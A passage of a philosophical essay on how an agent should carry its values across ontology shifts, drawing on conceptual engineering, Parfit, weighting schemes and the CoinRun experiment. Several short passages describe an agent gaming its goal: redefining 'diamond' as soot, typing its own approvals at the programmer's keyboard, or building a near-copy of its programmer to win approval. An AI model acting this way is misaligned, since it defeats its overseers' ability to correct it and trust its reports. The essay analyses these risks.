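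Two objections to this view seem to me harder to answer than any about natural kinds. One is that a value judgement needs other values to draw on. People thinking about chimpanzees can consider suffering, fairness and what they owe to infants, who can't speak either. An agent that values only diamonds has no other values to use in deciding whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts, so calling the choice a value judgement doesn't help it.

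An agent free to choose its successor concept could also choose an easy one. If it decides that "diamond" means soot, it can reach its new goal with a candle. Arbital suggests that the agent should treat the boundaries of what it values as a historical fact that its later actions can't change. That removes the incentive to choose an easy concept, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that history left the boundary open. As a workable compromise, the agent could choose by the standards it had before the shift, without first looking at how hard each candidate would be to achieve.

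### Improving a concept or changing the subject

Philosophers who deliberately revise concepts, a practice called conceptual engineering, have argued about how far a revision can go. Rudolf Carnap recommended replacing an inexact concept with an exact one that is similar, simple and useful in science. For example, he discussed replacing the everyday "fish" with a zoological concept that excludes whales, and "warm" with temperature. P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that such replacements don't solve philosophical problems about the everyday concept, because they change the subject. He compared them to handing a physiology textbook to someone who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart.

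Carnap answered that everyday language is like a pocketknife, useful for many jobs but worse at each than a tool made for it. This defence works if the job stays the same. A physicist who wants to predict how fast ice melts is better off with temperature than with felt warmth. But if someone wanted a warm house because she liked how it felt, and she got a roomful of glowing shuttle tiles that she could pick up without feeling any heat, she could fairly complain that the physicist had replaced her concept with a different one.

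In *Fixing Language* (2018), Herman Cappelen replies to Strawson that a subject is broader than an extension. When a country lets same-sex couples marry, "marriage" applies to more couples, but people who compare the marriage rate in 1950 with today's are still talking about the same subject. This seems right, and it allows a valued concept to survive some change in what it covers. But Cappelen offers no general rule for when a change has gone too far, so an agent couldn't use his account as a test. He also doubts that speakers have much control over what their words mean.

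Sally Haslanger asks what we want a concept to do. In a 2000 essay, she proposed, roughly, that to be a woman is to be socially subordinate because people see you as female. She wanted a concept that would help explain and fight injustice, and she hopes that one day there will be no women in this sense. Critics object that, on this definition, a powerful queen might not be a woman. Haslanger can answer that such cases matter little for her purpose, and that speakers may be wrong about what unites the people they call women.

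Even if one rejects the proposal, it shows that the best concept for explaining something need not be the best one for stating a goal. For example, a charity that exists to protect women's health would not want its duties to lapse when women stopped being subordinate. An agent choosing a successor concept should therefore ask what its goal was for, because the concept that most improves its theories may serve that purpose less well.

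### Passing value on by degrees

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined surgeons transplanting each half of a man's brain into a different body, with both people waking up with his memories and character. They can't both be him, since they are two people. Yet if only one half had survived, most of us would say that he had survived, and the survival of both halves can hardly be as bad as death. Parfit concluded that what matters is continuity of memories, intentions and character, rather than identity. This continuity can hold with two people at once and can be stronger or weaker.

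We can treat valued concepts in the same way. When "mother" splits, the man who made the promise can ask how much of what he cared about continues in his relation to each woman, without having to discover which one is *the* mother. He might care most about the one who raised him and somewhat about the others. With a successor to "person", we could likewise give a chimpanzee part of the concern that people give each other.

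Carlsmith offers a related reason not to worry about edge cases. If someone values life and comes across a self-replicating pattern in a computer simulation, the features that make it a doubtful example of life may also make it less valuable. This is reassuring for a person who occasionally meets such a pattern, but less so for an agent that tries to produce as much value as it can. Suppose the pattern has half the value of an ordinary living thing but takes a tenth of the resources to make. The agent gets five times as much value from the same resources by making patterns, so it will make only patterns.

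Degrees also cause trouble over a series of ontology shifts. Suppose an agent values a diamond and a ruby equally, and each shift passes on 90 per cent of a diamond's value to its successor while leaving rubies alone. After ten shifts a diamond has 35 per cent of its old value, and the agent would give up almost three diamonds for one ruby, though it never had a reason to prefer rubies. If each shift instead passes the full value to every successor, a stone that counts as diamond under two successors becomes worth two rubies when the agent learns about neutrons. The agent can avoid both results by requiring that the total value of its familiar cases stay the same after each shift, but it still has to decide how to divide that value between successors that apply to different stones.

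In *Value generalisation 2* (2026), Armstrong argues that an agent can drop "human" from its scientific model if atoms predict better. But if the agent values humans, some concept or mixture of concepts has to take over the role of "human" in its values, however little use it is for prediction. He adds that experiments can correct scientific concepts but not values. Requiring a replacement seems right for "human", but it is too strong as a general rule. If a machine hunted witches to cure disease, nothing should take over the role of "witch" in its goals.

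### Weighing the candidates

An agent could also leave the question open and act on several candidates at once. Recall the nurse who wanted what was good for her patients, and then found that she had been treating pleasure and the satisfaction of wishes as one thing. Suppose she gives pleasure a weight of 0.6 and wishes a weight of 0.4. As with the two masses, these weights are probabilities only if there is a fact about what she meant, and otherwise a compromise. She has to choose between two care plans:

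| Plan | Hours of pleasure | Wishes satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 10 | 2 |
| Home visits | 4 | 10 |

To add pleasure to wishes, she has to say how many hours of pleasure a satisfied wish is worth. Call this number $k$. The two plans are worth

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 2k = 6 + 0.8k \quad\text{and}\quad 0.6 \times 4 + 0.4 \times 10k = 2.4 + 4k.$$

If a wish is worth one hour, music scores higher, 6.8 to 6.4. If it is worth two, home visits score higher, 10.4 to 7.6. The two options tie at $k = 1.125$, and she can't tell from the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 whether her own $k$ is above or below that.

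She might set $k$ using her familiar cases. If an ordinary good day on her ward used to bring six hours of pleasure and three satisfied wishes, she could count those as equal, which makes a wish worth two hours. On a ward where good days brought six hours and six satisfied wishes, a wish would be worth one hour. Two nurses with the same old concept and the same weights would then choose different plans because they had worked on different wards.

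Another method gives the worst available plan a score of 0 on each candidate and the best plan a 1. Music is best for pleasure and worst for wishes, so it scores 0.6, and home visits score 0.4. Then a painful therapy becomes available that satisfies six wishes but leaves the patient ten hours worse off in pleasure. Home visits now score much higher on pleasure, because the therapy is so much worse, and their total rises to 0.82. Music stays at 0.6, and the therapy gets only 0.2. The nurse now prefers home visits because of a plan she would never choose. People who try to weigh rival moral theories have the same difficulty.

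The diamond agent has an easier problem than the nurse, because both of its candidates for "carbon" count atoms and it can set the scales so that they agree about natural stones. But the goals people care about most are more like the nurse's.

### Acting only where the candidates agree

An agent can avoid comparing the scales by acting only when every candidate favours the same option. For example, the nurse can safely prefer a plan that brings both more pleasure and more satisfied wishes. This policy barely restricts the diamond agent. It can make all its diamonds from carbon-12, which every candidate counts as carbon, and leave carbon-14 alone.

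The policy doesn't settle the choice between music and home visits. Doing nothing is a third plan, and the candidates may disagree about that too. Some designs for cautious agents therefore rank each option by its worst score on any candidate, but the ranking then depends on how the candidates' scales are compared. If a wish is worth one hour, the worst score is 2 for music and 4 for home visits, so the nurse chooses home visits. If a wish is worth three hours, the worst scores are 6 and 4, so she chooses music. In both cases, she would have chosen the other plan if she had used the weights.

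Caution is still a good policy where an agent gives up little by choosing options that satisfy every candidate, and an agent that knows its goal has splintered can look for such options. Carlsmith also notes that an agent is less likely to run into strange edge cases of a concept when it uses the concept to limit its behaviour than when it tries to maximise it. For example, someone who tries not to lie will meet fewer puzzles about honesty than someone who tries to be as honest as possible.

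### Asking someone

Arbital recommends that an agent with several matches for its goal ask its programmers, rather than pursue a mixture of the matches on the assumption that one is correct. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a similar experiment. In the video game of that name, a character runs through a level and gets a reward for reaching a coin. The researchers trained agents on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin and stopped giving rewards. An ordinary agent ignored the coin and ran to the right. The researchers' program found two goals that fitted its training and produced an image of each. A person picked the image that showed the right goal, and the agent then trained itself to pursue it.

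That one answer was enough because the person knew what she wanted. Asking works when only the agent's concept has split into several. With chimpanzees, the person's concept has split too, and she may have no answer until she is asked and has to invent one.

A person's answer may depend on how the agent describes the case. According to an old story, Plato defined a human as a featherless biped, and Diogenes held up a plucked chicken. Armstrong gave an AI model, Claude Fable 5, a version in which Diogenes grips a small pale fellow by the neck and argues that he is too stupid to be human. The model replied that the fellow was clearly human, without considering that he might be a chicken. A person who relies on an agent's summary could make the same mistake. To ask a fair question, the agent must already know which features matter, which is part of what it was trying to learn.

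An agent told to ask a person also has to find that person in its new model. Suppose it must ask Maria, its programmer, whom its old model represents as an arrangement of indivisible atoms. Its new model contains no such atoms, so it can't find Maria to ask her what "Maria" should now mean. Its designers could avoid this by defining her answers as whatever arrives from a certain keyboard, but then the agent could type the answers itself.

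The commenter who thought an agent could simply relearn "diamond" under the new physics gives the same answer for "programmer". That is a good answer when only the physics has changed, because Maria, the woman at the desk, is still the best candidate by every criterion. It is less good if someone has since made a working copy of her brain, or if a program trained on her messages now replies for her. Each can answer questions as Maria would, and the old cases don't determine whether either is the person to ask.

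The problem is worse when an agent badly wants approval. Carlsmith recounts Yudkowsky's argument that an agent told to make whatever people say is a paperclip would search for boundary cases of "ask", "us" and "say yes". It might find that the easiest way to get Maria's approval is to build something that barely counts as Maria. Carlsmith replies that these concepts only have to withstand the pressure the agent actually puts on them, so they needn't be perfect if the agent isn't trying to collect as many approvals as possible.

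The order of the questions matters as well. While there is only one Maria, the agent can ask her whether it should take instructions from a copy of her or from a program that writes in her style. Her answers cover only the changes that she and the agent can foresee.
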